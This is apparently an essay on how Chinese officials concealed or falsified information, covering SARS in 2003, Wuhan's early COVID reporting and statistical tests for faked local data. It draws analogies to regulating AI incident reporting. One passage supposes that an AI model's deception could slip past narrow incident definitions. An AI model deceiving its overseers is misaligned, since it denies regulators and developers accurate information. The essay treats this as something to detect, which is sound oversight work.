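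Henderson's explanation fits Guangdong before late January well but fits Beijing in April badly, since doctors there had already diagnosed the patients whom the city was hiding. The party-state added the means to keep the secret for longer. It could classify a disease, order every newspaper to drop the story, and control the next job of almost anyone who might object.

### Orders from the top

The State Council's meeting on 2 April had little effect on lower officials. On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, warned officials against covering up cases and demanded accurate and prompt reports. Huang argues that this warning worked, unlike the government's meeting, because the Party had made its priorities unmistakable.

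Three days later the Party removed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong. The city's Party secretary, who outranked the mayor, made a self-criticism for supplying late and wrong data. Every province now had to report each day's cases by noon the next day. The State Council sent inspectors to 26 provinces to search records for unreported cases and dismiss lax officials. By 8 May the authorities had dismissed or penalised more than 120 officials, and by the end of the month they had disciplined nearly 1,000. Within a few days, both the chance of discovery and the penalty in the concealment inequality had risen.

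The same orders set off a huge campaign. The government set aside 2 billion yuan for SARS control and offered patients free treatment. Local officials sealed off villages, apartment blocks and campuses. Beijing had 18,000 people in quarantine by 7 May, and Guangdong mobilised 80 million people to clean houses and streets.

The leadership was able to act within days, but outsiders had supplied much of the pressure for this change of course and some of the facts. In early April the WHO advised travellers to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong, and foreign newspapers were calling the Chinese figures false. TIME later reported that the WHO had raised Jiang's allegations directly with Chinese leaders. On 13 April, five days after Jiang's account appeared, Wen described the overall situation as grave.

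The epidemic began to slow in late May. The WHO lifted its advice against travel to Beijing on 24 June, about nine weeks after the dismissals, and the last two patients left hospital on 16 August.

The campaign probably helped, but its timing is weaker evidence of that than it seems. Guangdong's epidemic had peaked and declined in February without any national campaign. Hong Kong had no Communist Party apparatus to mobilise its residents, yet according to the SARS Expert Committee's *SARS in Hong Kong*, the WHO removed the city from its list of affected areas on 23 June, a day before lifting its travel advice on Beijing. Doctors everywhere had no vaccine, so they relied on finding cases, isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. China showed that it could do this quickly and on a vast scale once its leaders gave the order. The weeks of delay before the order did the most harm, and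 the head of the WHO's Beijing office said that the city had lost the whole of March.

### Candour or caution?

Officials reported more cases after 20 April, but it is harder to say whether they had become more honest, because the leadership was punishing several things at once. The official complaint against most of the disciplined officials was a "slack" response, which could mean hiding cases or failing to prevent them. Many local leaders also had to sign pledges that made them personally responsible for SARS cases in their areas, whatever the state of their hospitals. Huang points out that these pledges gave officials who then faced an outbreak a new reason to lie. He adds that manipulation of the figures remained a serious problem after 17 April; reported cases fell soon after senior leaders demanded fewer cases.

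Other officials protected themselves by doing too much, since needless quarantine was safer for a local leader than a reputation for being soft. Until 2 June, Shanghai quarantined people from badly affected regions for ten days even if they had no symptoms.

The rules on speaking in public changed much less. On 12 May the government issued regulations that required officials to report health emergencies truthfully and on time. The same day a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread rumours about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. Police investigated 107 cases of people spreading such "rumours" by phone or online. Some of those arrested had only passed on information to friends or colleagues.

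When SARS returned to Guangdong in the winter, officials announced confirmed and suspected cases, but the authorities also detained and questioned journalists from the newspaper that had broken the story. By then, China had started an online system that let hospitals report suspected cases directly to Beijing. Officials seem to have learned to tell their superiors quickly and leave it to them to tell anyone else.

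Other doctors would have learned the same thing from Jiang's later life. He remained under state surveillance until he died in 2023, according to Emily Feng's *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies at 91* (2023). His daughter-in-law told reporters that she was not allowed to attend the funeral (Hong Kong Free Press, *Doctor who exposed China's 2003 SARS cover-up dies at 91*, 2023). Censors even removed his name from the Chinese internet. The minister he had contradicted lost his job, but a young doctor deciding whether to write a similar letter would probably think first about what happened to Jiang.

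SARS shows how bad news can stall in a party-state and how fast officials can move once the leadership insists, but not how often either happens. People know about the hidden patients because the disease crossed borders and a retired surgeon wrote a letter. There is no scandal or inquiry when a county conceals a small outbreak that dies out by itself, and usually no inquiry when a county reports one on the first day and contains it. SARS was neither kind of outbreak, and a researcher would need to count both kinds to estimate how often officials conceal outbreaks.

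## Case report: Wuhan in 2019 and 2020

After SARS, China built an online system through which hospitals could report a dangerous infection to the national disease centre in Beijing within hours. It cost 730 million yuan, according to Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of the centre, in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. In March 2019 the centre's director, Gao Fu, said he was "very confident" that SARS would not happen again. By 30 December, hospitals in Wuhan were treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia, but nobody in the city had entered the cases into the system. Gao learned of them that evening from online group chats, according to the political scientist Dali Yang in Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020).

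### How the system was meant to work

China's online disease reporting system started on 1 January 2004. Until then, local offices had passed disease figures upward once a month, one level at a time. In the new system, as Lv and colleagues describe it, a doctor reports a case to the hospital's public health office, which enters it online. The entry alerts the district's disease control centre and goes into a database that health officials in Beijing can read. Liu (2021) writes in *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* that more than five cases of unexplained pneumonia in one area should automatically trigger an investigation.

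China's disease reporting system worked well for known diseases. In November 2019 the national disease control centre warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases, according to a *New York Times* investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2020. In July 2019, more than 8,200 officials had practised tracing a feverish traveller from abroad.

A new disease has no entry on the standard list, so hospitals had to report it as "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (cause). This part of the system was much weaker. Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, examined it at two hospitals in Anhui province in spring 2016. Trained officers checked 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections and found 335 who met the official definition. The hospitals had reported none of them to the national system. In 76 per cent of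 follow-up interviews, the responsible doctor said they had not known about the system. Doctors who did know about it still had to persuade a supervisor, a director and then a committee of experts before a case could be reported.

Nobody in Anhui seems to have been hiding an outbreak. Laboratories tested most of the patients for influenza and found only seasonal strains. Failing to report cases was therefore normal in this part of the system, and some of the failure to report in Wuhan in December may have been equally routine.

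During a bird flu outbreak in 2013, the authorities let doctors report without the committee's approval. They received 1,118 reports in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. Laboratories could not keep up, and the authorities brought the committees back. Xiang and colleagues estimate that hospitals would file hundreds of thousands of reports a year if they followed the definition strictly.

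The law gave hospitals little reason to use the system. Lv and colleagues found that the law punished people for concealing or delaying a report, but not for reporting by another route. The two-hour deadline for entering an unknown infectious disease appeared only in a technical standard without legal force. The national centre in Beijing could advise hospitals and local disease control centres but not give them orders. Under a 2007 law, local governments managed every health emergency below the most serious level and decided whether to warn the public, so hospitals in Wuhan took orders from the city.

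### 27 to 31 December

By late December doctors around Wuhan were calling their local disease control centres about patients whose pneumonia did not respond to treatment. Many of the patients had a connection to the Huanan seafood market. Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a provincial hospital, raised the alarm on 27 December and had reported seven cases by the 29th, more than the system's threshold. Yang points out in an interview (Peaple, 2024, *Dali Yang*) that three of the seven belonged to a family that had not been to the market.

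On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission ordered every hospital to email it details of such cases by 4 p.m. and warned staff not to release information without permission. By then, local offices had counted 25 cases. Yang told *The New York Times* that local health officials had clearly chosen to avoid the reporting system because they wanted to handle the outbreak within the province. Somebody leaked the commission's orders, and Gao saw them that evening. He called Wuhan and then alerted the National Health Commission, the ministry above his centre. The first national experts were in Wuhan by the next morning. On 31 December the city announced 27 cases, and the government told the WHO's office in Beijing.

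Someone else in Beijing may have known about the virus before Gao did. A private laboratory had reportedly shared its data on the virus with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a central body. Swaine (2020), in *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, could not establish how the academy responded.

The silence of local officials kept Beijing from learning of the outbreak for three days after Zhang's first alert. The delay was about two weeks if counted from 16 December, when Ai Fen, a department head at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a patient with what she called "a baffling high fever". Three more weeks then passed before anyone told the public that the disease was spreading between people. An unused reporting system cannot by itself explain those three weeks, because Beijing already knew about the outbreak.

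Ai also prompted the best-known warning. On 30 December she photographed a laboratory report, circled the words "SARS coronavirus" in red and sent it to colleagues. Li Wenliang, a 34-year-old ophthalmologist at her hospital, passed the warning to former classmates in a private chat group, writing that there were seven cases of SARS. The virus was actually a new relative of the one that causes SARS. The hospital's disciplinary committee reprimanded Ai severely. On 2 January national television reported that police had punished eight doctors for "rumor-mongering", and the next day police made Li sign a letter acknowledging that his message was illegal. Yang called the campaign "intimidation of an entire profession" in *China didn’t warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (Associated Press, 2020).

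### 1 to 23 January

Wuhan closed the market on 1 January. Hospitals finally entered some of the first cases into the system on 3 January, but officials now controlled which other cases they could enter. A district official told Wuhan Central Hospital to report "only after superiors had notified us". Experts at the hospital, district, city and province each had to examine a suspected case before anyone could report it as confirmed. The city's diagnostic manual counted only patients who had been to the market or had been in close contact with someone who had. According to Swaine, officials were to pass on these criteria only by telephone, in person or by voice message, which leaves little for an inspector to find.

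Wuhan then held its annual political meetings from 6 to 10 January, and the province held its own in the city from 11 to 17 January. Local leaders use such meetings to present their achievements.

| Date | What Wuhan announced | What others knew or did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 27 cases, seven of them critical | A later study found 104 cases from December | Good Authority |
| 6–10 January | No update | City political meetings | Lv and colleagues |
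| 11 January | 41 confirmed cases | More than 100 suspected cases | Liu |
| 12–17 January | No new cases | Provincial political meetings | Lv and colleagues |
| 18 January | 4 new cases | | NZ Herald |
| 19 January | 17 new cases | Visiting experts convinced of the danger | NZ Herald |
| 20 January | 136 new cases | | NZ Herald |

Liu interviewed a Wuhan doctor, identified by a pseudonym, who had attended a meeting at the city's health commission on 10 January. The doctor described a dispute in which experts from Beijing wanted the city to report suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The next day the city announced only the 41 confirmed cases.

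Reports of new cases resumed the day after the provincial meetings ended, and Lv and colleagues take this as evidence that officials were protecting the meetings. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the narrow case definition and the layers of approval would have held the count down with or without the meetings. The national centre also registered no cases between 5 and 17 January, and the Associated Press could not determine whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them.

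On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. The next day the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, held a secret teleconference with health officials. According to a memo quoted in the Macau Daily Times, he said that the situation had "changed significantly". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) reports that Ma was passing on instructions from Xi, the premier and a vice premier. On 15 January the national disease centre declared its highest level of emergency but did not announce it publicly. Ma reportedly advised Wuhan that day to restrict large gatherings. Three days later a showcase housing district in the city held its New Year banquet for tens of thousands of people.

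A new group of senior experts led by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor known for his work on SARS, arrived on 18 January. Zhong did not trust what local officials told him, so he had asked Wuhan doctors beforehand whether any hospital staff had caught the disease. On 20 January, after the group had reported to the State Council, Zhong announced that the disease was spreading from person to person. Xi made his first public comment on the outbreak the same day. The government sealed off Wuhan on 23 January, when the virus had made more than 800 people ill and killed 26, by the official count.

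### Local officials, Beijing or the experts?

Local concealment fits the last days of December best. Hospitals telephoned their local offices, but the information stopped there, with officials who answered to the city and the province. Steimer's (2024) profile of Yang, *A professor’s unique position helps him unravel the early days*, mentions evidence that provincial authorities removed some cases from the reporting system before Beijing saw them. Officials also had obvious motives, since Wuhan had just hosted the World Military Games and was eager to boost its economy.

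Local leaders may have thought they were hiding something small. Shao Yiming, a virologist at the national centre, believed they expected the outbreak to fade away as bird flu had. If so, their conduct was less wicked, but they still concealed the outbreak.

On 27 January the mayor of Wuhan admitted that the city had disclosed information too slowly, but said that the law had limited what he could release and that he had not known how serious the situation was. The law offers him some support because, as The Regulatory Review explains, it relied more on national experts than on local governments for authoritative announcements about an epidemic. However, the 2007 emergency law let local governments issue warnings, and Wuhan had published a case count on 31 December, which national health officials say Beijing ordered. The mayor's defence also covers only what the city told the public, since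 no rule required it to keep suspected cases from the national centre.

Central control of information explains much of what happened later. On 3 January the National Health Commission reportedly told private laboratories to stop testing samples and to release no results, as local officials had done on 30 December. Swaine thinks the aim was to confine the work to laboratories with proper safety equipment. That is plausible, but handling samples safely does not require withholding results. According to ABC News' *Toxic*, health officials in Beijing barred researchers from working with a scientist who had sequenced the virus, and closed his laboratory as early as 6 January.

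The six days from 14 to 20 January are the clearest case. National leaders were worried enough to order preparations, but officials kept saying there was no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. The Associated Press estimates that more than 3,000 people had caught the virus by the end of this period. Some experts it consulted thought leaders had wanted to avoid panic, and noted that they had acted quickly in private. Xi later said he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January. If so, the top leadership knew of it almost two weeks before Xi spoke about it publicly. But control from Beijing doesn't explain why Gao had to learn of the outbreak from a chat group, or why Wuhan held its banquet after Ma had advised against large gatherings.

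The experts also made a serious mistake. SARS had jumped to people from animals on sale in Guangdong, and most of the early Wuhan patients had some link to a market, so investigators concluded that animals at the market were infecting people and that the virus would spread slowly. Yang says that some leading experts also wanted a narrow case definition because it was flu season and a broad one would have meant testing too many patients. The experience of 2013 shows that this concern was real.

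The case definition required contact with the market, so it hid evidence that market animals were not the only source of infection. If they had been, new cases without a market connection should have stopped after the market closed. Such patients kept arriving at Wuhan's hospitals, but the definition left them out of the count. One large hospital broke the rules by running its own tests, concluded that the disease was contagious and tried to tell the authorities. It is unclear how far experts were responsible for the definition. Lv and colleagues state that the city added the market requirement by changing the national team's protocol, whereas Yang writes that experts also favoured it. Neither account explains why police punished doctors.

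The same officials could have been both mistaken and secretive, and each failing made the other worse. Experts sent from Beijing formed their view from the cases that local officials let them see, so concealment in Wuhan caused some of the honest uncertainty in Beijing. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who visited on 9 January, recalled that local officials had compared the illness to seasonal flu and "sounded very relaxed".

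None of this depends on where the virus came from. Lv and colleagues considered whether local governments had covered up a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They found that this did not fit the record, because the institute belonged to the central government and local officials had neither the authority nor a reason to protect it.

### Yang, the reviewers and Swaine

Yang's book *Wuhan* (2024) combines all three explanations. Yang describes China as "fragmented authoritarianism", in which power looks concentrated at the top but many offices share authority over a field such as health. On 19 January, Wuhan's authorities said they had done well under the National Health Commission's leadership. The commission said it had also done well, but that the main responsibility was local. Yang reads both statements as preparation for blaming someone else. This avoidance of responsibility and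 the experts' shared belief in an animal source kept anyone from acting on what several laboratories and dozens of doctors already knew.

Cheng praises the book's evidence, much of which censors later altered or removed, and adds that information stalled between offices at the same level as well as on its way up. Ran Ran (2024), reviewing the book for *The China Quarterly*, asks why the health system was still so fragmented, given that Xi has spent years pulling power back to Beijing through inspections and anti-corruption campaigns and that recent research finds local officials carrying out central orders too zealously. Ran suggests that leaders may have kept the system fragmented because this obscures who is to blame when policies fail. That is a proposal for research, not a finding, but it fits the later pattern of punishments.

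Yang also argues that with free reporting China would have had a "real and non-trivial chance" of containing the outbreak. *The New York Times* cites two studies that quantify the weaker claim that earlier action could have limited it. According to one, acting a week earlier in January could have cut infections by two-thirds, and according to the other, acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95 per cent of China's cases. These estimates assume that officials would have acted as forcefully on a few dozen cases as they did on several hundred. Many other governments had ample warning by February and still lost weeks, so better information alone might not have been enough.

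Swaine takes a more favourable view of Beijing, arguing that the central authorities mostly followed established procedure. They sent experts, waited for their findings, set up a command structure and then acted with "at times ruthless efficiency". Swaine finds no proof that anyone deliberately covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious, and no direct evidence that fear of reporting bad news caused the delay. Swaine suggests that the delay may instead have come from strict diagnostic criteria, a habit of deciding by consensus, and reluctance to disrupt the country's biggest holiday without certainty.

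Swaine's argument is a useful check on the more dramatic versions of the story, but it sets a high standard of proof. Officials who kept more than 100 suspected cases out of the count need not have known how contagious the disease was. Swaine also relied almost entirely on open Chinese sources, in which officials would be unlikely to admit they were afraid. And Swaine concedes that the reporting system failed, that national health officials repeated local officials' optimistic claims, and that China lost about a month.

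Lv and colleagues attribute the slow start to uneven centralisation. After SARS, Beijing had centralised the flow of information but left local leaders with authority over emergencies and over the careers of the people entering the data. Yang adds that Party rules now require officials to refer major matters to their superiors, which makes them slower to act alone, and that Xi later complained of having to make every decision.

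Local officials in Wuhan could therefore have too much power over reporting and still be too timid to act on their own. The city could keep cases out of a national database, but no hospital director wanted to be the first to isolate every patient with a fever. Lv and colleagues propose giving health authorities binding power over disease reporting, a form of further centralisation, but they doubt this would be enough while local leaders' careers depend on growth and social stability.

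### Who was punished, and the inquiry into Li's case

The central government dismissed two health officials early on, and on 13 February it removed the Party secretaries of Hubei province and Wuhan. It also removed or disciplined hundreds of lower officials. Swaine found no central official who lost a post over the outbreak. The health minister was among those dismissed in 2003, so central officials had even less to fear this time.

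Li died of COVID-19 on 7 February, and the public was furious. The National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption agency, sent investigators to Wuhan that day and published their report on 19 March. They found that the police had issued an improper letter of reprimand and not followed correct procedure, according to a translation by the China Media Project (2020). They accepted that Li had meant to warn colleagues so they could protect themselves. They also concluded that Li had helped to control the epidemic, China Daily reported. Wuhan's police withdrew the letter and apologised within hours, according to Sixth Tone (2020). Taiwan News reported that a deputy chief received a demerit and the officer who had reprimanded Li received an admonition.

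The inquiry was narrow. It examined the conduct of a police station and mostly recounted events the public already knew, but did not examine why the police had treated a doctor's warning as a crime. An accompanying interview published by the state news agency stressed that Li was a Party member and accused "hostile forces" of presenting him as a hero who opposed the system.

Another doctor in Li's position would have seen the state admit that the reprimand was wrong, but only after Li's death and a national outcry, and with very little consequence for the people responsible. In the concealment model, the inquiry did little to reduce the risk of reporting honestly and added almost nothing to the penalty for silencing an honest report.

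### When officials can hold up a report

The reporting system was fast and covered nearly every hospital of any size, but it relied on people to enter cases, and local leaders could stop them with a telephone call. A hospital faced no penalty for not reporting, but reporting against orders would anger the people who controlled its director's career. An online portal for AI incidents would have the same weakness if a developer or a provincial office had to approve each report first. Lv and colleagues suggest connecting the disease system directly to hospitals' diagnostic records so that it could detect an outbreak without anyone's permission. An equivalent system for AI would send test logs to the regulator automatically.

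Even when reports are delivered automatically, someone must define what counts as a case. In Wuhan, whoever wrote that definition decided what Beijing would see, and no one had to falsify a record. China's cybersecurity incident rules cover harm to networks, systems or data, so they could exclude early signs of an AI model's deception in the same way. A broad definition can bring in too many reports. The 2013 bird flu reports overwhelmed the laboratories within weeks, and language models produce strange outputs far more often than hospitals see unexplained pneumonia. A regulator that wants early and doubtful reports needs enough staff to sort through them, or it will end up narrowing the definition itself.

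China has since revised its health-reporting laws and added sources of information that hospitals' superiors cannot easily control, including public hotlines and data on online drug sales. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, gives a qualified yes, but considers the uncertain first days of an outbreak the hardest test, because local officials may still suffer for being candid.

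In January 2020 the information that changed minds in Beijing came largely from people whom Wuhan's leaders did not control. Thailand found an infected traveller, experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen recognised the risk of human transmission, and Zhong asked doctors instead of officials. Foreign researchers can similarly discover and report failures in an AI model that its developer has released abroad. If the model is still inside the company, there may be no outsider who can discover them.

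## Statistical detection of falsified local data

Routine statistics are better than single cases such as SARS or Wuhan for estimating how often officials deceive their superiors. Chinese local governments regularly report growth, pollution and accidents, and researchers can test thousands of these reports for signs of falsification.

Researchers mostly use two methods to detect falsified local data. One is to compare a reported figure with another that should move with it and is harder to fake. If a county reports 12 per cent more factory output but its factories used no more electricity, the discrepancy needs explaining. The other is to look for bunching, where more reports than expected fall just on the safe side of a target. Neither method shows falsification directly, so researchers have to ask whether honest officials could have produced the pattern.

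Officials can gain a lot from false figures. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) found that mayors' reported results in enforcing the One Child Policy predicted their promotion, while a measure that nobody had manipulated did not. The study's explanation is that the government wanted to promote able people but underestimated how hard it was to verify their results.

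### Growth and electricity

In 2007 Li Keqiang, who was then running Liaoning province and later became premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made". He judged Liaoning's economy by electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank lending. Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, developed a test based on this idea.

Wallace took each province's reported GDP growth and subtracted its growth in electricity use. Officials have less reason to falsify the electricity figures, because newspapers report GDP but few people notice electricity use. A gap between the two can have an innocent cause, since a province that replaces steelworks with software companies will see its GDP grow faster than its electricity use. Wallace therefore asked whether the gap widened in years when a province changed its Party secretary or governor, because promotions are at stake then and officials gain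 most from reporting high growth.

The annual data cover 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009. In years with a change of leader, reported growth exceeded electricity growth by about one percentage point more than in other years, after adjusting for industrial growth and other differences between provinces. In quarterly data for 2001 to 2008, the difference was 1.2 to 1.5 points. An extra 1.5 points could turn a middling province with 10 per cent growth into a top performer.

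These estimates are imprecise, and three of the four annual results are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The quarterly results are statistically stronger, but Wallace counted every quarter of a turnover year as a turnover, so the roughly 700 observations contain less information than 700 independent ones would.

An honest leader could also produce this pattern by stimulating the economy before a promotion, especially through services and other activities that use little electricity. Wallace tested for this by controlling for construction growth and the size of the service sector, and still found the pattern. But the service sector's share of an economy changes slowly, so it would be a poor measure of a one-year burst of spending. Wallace accepts that a real boom might explain some or all of the effect.

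Energy figures can also be unreliable. Around 2000, when the government was closing small coal mines for safety reasons, official statistics understated coal use. A later correction made reported electricity growth jump.

Even if provincial leaders inflated the figures, they may not have fooled anyone. Li plainly knew about the practice. Wallace suggests that local officials who report high growth may be showing superiors that they understand the political game. An official who hides a danger, by contrast, deprives the leadership of information it needs.

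### How much the national statisticians correct

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines how well the centre corrects local figures. Local statistical offices formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments fund them and decide their staff's promotions. The bureau therefore calculates its own national total from the underlying company survey data, economic censuses and government records, rather than simply adding up what the provinces report.

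From the mid-2000s the provinces' GDP figures added up to about 5 per cent more than the bureau's national figure. On the production side, the whole gap came from industry. The bureau must have been cutting the numbers it received, because in 2007 the output that large industrial firms reported in the annual survey exceeded the bureau's figure for all of Chinese industry, a figure that also covered the small firms the survey left out.

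Part of such a gap can arise without falsification, because two provinces may both count the output of a company that operates in both. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the accounts with value-added tax receipts. Officials can easily invent sales for a growth report, but a company that declares the same sales to the tax office has to pay tax on them. By this measure, the bureau's corrections were roughly accurate until 2007 or 2008 and then became too small. Chen and colleagues estimate that growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate. If an economy officially grew by 8 per cent a year but really grew by 6.2 per cent, its reported size would be about 11 per cent too large after six years.

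Tax receipts can also lag behind output for reasons other than falsification, such as weaker enforcement or a change in the rules. Chen and colleagues checked their result with a second method. They measured how local GDP was related before 2008 to night-time light seen from satellites, electricity use, rail freight, trade and national tax revenue, then used that relationship to predict GDP in later years. The official figures again looked too high, and the largest corrections were mostly in the same provinces. This method assumes that the relationship did not change after 2008, although China's economy was changing quickly. The similar results make an innocent explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

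The centre thus knew that local figures were inflated and removed much of the excess, but its corrections did not grow when the inflation did. Such statistics cannot show whether local officials had fooled the bureau or national leaders were content with a flattering total. The difference would matter a great deal for an AI failure, because leaders can act on what they know even if they publish something else.

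### A worked example of bunching

Suppose a city measures air pollution on a scale where 100 or less counts as a good day, and its leaders are judged by the number of good days. The table shows hypothetical figures for 300 days with readings fairly close to that limit.

| Pollution reading | Honest reports | Falsified reports | Real clean-up, honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86–90 | 60 | 60 | 66 |
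| 91–95 | 56 | 56 | 62 |
| 96–100 | 52 | 76 | 57 |
| 101–105 | 48 | 24 | 48 |
| 106–110 | 44 | 44 | 38 |
| 111–115 | 40 | 40 | 29 |
| Good days | 168 | 192 | 185 |

In the column of honest reports, the number of days falls by four from each band to the next. In the falsified column, officials have taken half of the 48 days that were just over the limit and recorded them as just under it. The count therefore drops from 76 to 24 at exactly the point where the city's score changes. The neighbouring bands can also be used to estimate roughly how many days officials moved. If the honest pattern held, the band just below the limit would contain 52 days instead of 76, so officials moved about 24.

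Chance is a poor explanation for a drop this large. Of 100 unfalsified readings in the two bands beside the limit, about 52 would fall on the safe side, with a standard deviation of 5, and 76 is almost five standard deviations above that. With only ten readings, a seven-to-three split would be very weak evidence of falsification.

The last column shows what might happen if the city closed factories on bad days. Many readings improve, but whether a particular day ends at 97 or 103 still depends on the wind. The improved days therefore spread across several bands, with no sharp drop in the number of days at 100. Bunching is good evidence of falsification only where officials cannot control the real outcome precisely.

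### Blue-sky days

Chinese cities faced a similar limit. Air pollution made up 20 points of a city's environmental quality grade in the national assessment, and a day with a pollution index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". From 2006 to 2010, a city got all 20 points if more than 85 per cent of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30 per cent were. Between those levels the score was proportional, and each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point.

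*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* examined the published index for 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009 and found a significant break at the limit of 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, pointed out that even unfalsified data would show a break there because of how the index was calculated. Each city converted the concentrations of three pollutants to a common scale and took the highest result, but the conversion formula changes at 100. For sulphur dioxide, one index point just above 100 covers about three times as wide a range of concentrations as one just below.

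Ghanem and Zhang avoided the problem by obtaining the underlying pollutant concentrations, which the government had kept confidential, for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They focused on PM10, the small airborne particles responsible for about 74 per cent of the days that missed the standard. For each city, they estimated how common readings were just below and just above the limit, and tested whether there were suspiciously many just below it.

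Ghanem and Zhang found a suspicious break in 61 cities and none in 50. Their test wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest cities, so chance would account for only five or six of the 61. The test flagged Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. They found no comparable evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely pushed a city over the limit, so officials would have gained little by falsifying those readings.

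They also compared pairs of cities with similar geography in similar weather, using visibility readings from weather stations, whose staff had no stake in the results. Suspicious reports were more likely on days with little wind and good visibility. Pollution builds up when there is little wind, and residents are less likely to doubt the official number when the air looks clear.

The best innocent explanation is that cities really did clean the air on days when they were near the limit. They did sometimes close factories or take cars off the road. Ghanem and Zhang reply that no city can control its average precisely enough to keep it on one side of an exact number, because wind and thousands of polluters also affect it. This is a strong argument, although they still call their evidence suggestive.

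Officials may have been able to lower reported pollution without inventing readings. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 measurements in a day, so a city could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment. The case definition in Wuhan could similarly change the total by changing what was counted.

The 50 cities that passed the test may still have falsified their data. A city that subtracted the same amount from every reading would shift its whole distribution without creating a break. The test is also a poor measure of how much data was falsified, because a stronger result means greater confidence that something is wrong, not more false days. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that between 4 and 16.8 per cent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were manipulated, which would be between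 11 and 47 days in a year with 280 of them. Automatic monitors have since made this kind of falsification harder.

### Growth targets and death ceilings

Bunching is harder to interpret where officials have more control over the outcome being measured. According to Good Authority's *Here's why it matters*, very few provinces report growth below their target and many report growth just above it. Some of these provinces may really have met their targets, since a governor can raise the year's growth by bringing forward a road project in November. Others may have chosen targets that were easy to meet.

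Reporting accidental deaths is closer to reporting an AI failure, because officials have to disclose something that went wrong. Fisman and Wang's 2017 study, *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, examined a programme that from 2004 gave each province "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling could damage officials' chances of promotion. The study found many more reported death totals just under the ceiling than just over it.

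Officials can track the death toll during the year and take real steps to stay under the ceiling, an option a city lacks with its daily air quality. A province two deaths below its ceiling in December might close its most dangerous mines until January. This would save lives, and it could produce bunching below the ceiling without any falsification. The explanation is less convincing for road deaths, since nobody can stop traffic accidents at a chosen number. Fisman and Wang treat the break as suggestive of manipulation, and the pattern alone supports little more than that. They also found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that extended safety incentives to city officials. That could mean that the incentives worked, that more officials now had a reason to hide deaths, or both.

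When officials must keep deaths under a ceiling, they have the most reason to lie about the death that would take them over it. Officials well below the ceiling lose little by reporting one more death, and those far above it can't get back under by hiding one. AI companies have no comparable allowance for alarming test results, so the first incident a company reports might prompt the regulator to step in.

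### The notices of 2026

Statistical tests can only suggest that data were falsified, but official inspectors can confirm it by examining a company's books. China's authorities have published cases of falsified data for years. Caixin's *Five Regions Caught Telling Companies to Cook Their Books* (2018) reported on about 200 enterprises whose figures were "seriously exaggerated" with help from local governments. Some statistical officials had filled in the false numbers themselves. Caixin's *China Orders Six Provinces to Get Data Fabrication Under Control* (2023) reported that the statistics bureau told six provinces in December 2023 to control fabrication. The same month, the Party added statistical falsification to its disciplinary rules.

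The 2026 notices came during a broader campaign. Xinhua's *Sacrificing environment for economic growth, official draws scrutiny* (2026) describes a study programme, running from late February through July, on what counts as good performance by an official. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), the Party's disciplinary body, published cases as warnings.

Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, added 2.83 billion yuan to its reported revenue for 2024 by collecting land fees and then returning them. The city had allocated 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies free of charge. It then assigned prices to the plots and had the companies pay "land allocation fees", according to Wei's *Just how far are China's local officials going* (2026). The finance department recorded the payments as revenue and returned the money as compensation for expropriated land. Officials repeated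 this 18 times with one plot, which never changed hands, according to China Economic Review's *Nanning city "sold" same plot of land 18 times* (2026). Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026) connects the scheme to the collapse of income from land and to pressure to meet economic targets.

Money did move in Nanning, so an inspector who compared the revenue account with the companies' payments would have found that they matched. Only someone who traced the money back out of the account would have seen the fraud. Officials who know which records their superiors use as a check can make those records agree.

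In July a notice criticised the cities of Zhangzhou and Nanping in Fujian province. Zhang (2026), in *人民锐评：严查假数字背后的“假整改”*, a commentary for the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, discusses Zhangzhou's Changtai district. Superiors had already issued documents and named the places at fault, yet from January to May 2026 the misreporting rate for the output of Changtai's larger industrial firms was still 28.28 per cent. Zhang calls the response to the earlier warnings sham rectification and says some problem areas even received rewards instead of punishment. According to an earlier notice, districts of Nanjing had been "buying" export figures from other places to improve their rankings.

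*China Names and Shames Local Officials Over Hidden Debt Violations* (Cheng, 2026) reported that in September the CCDI and the finance ministry named local officials for taking on new hidden debt or overstating how much old debt they had resolved.

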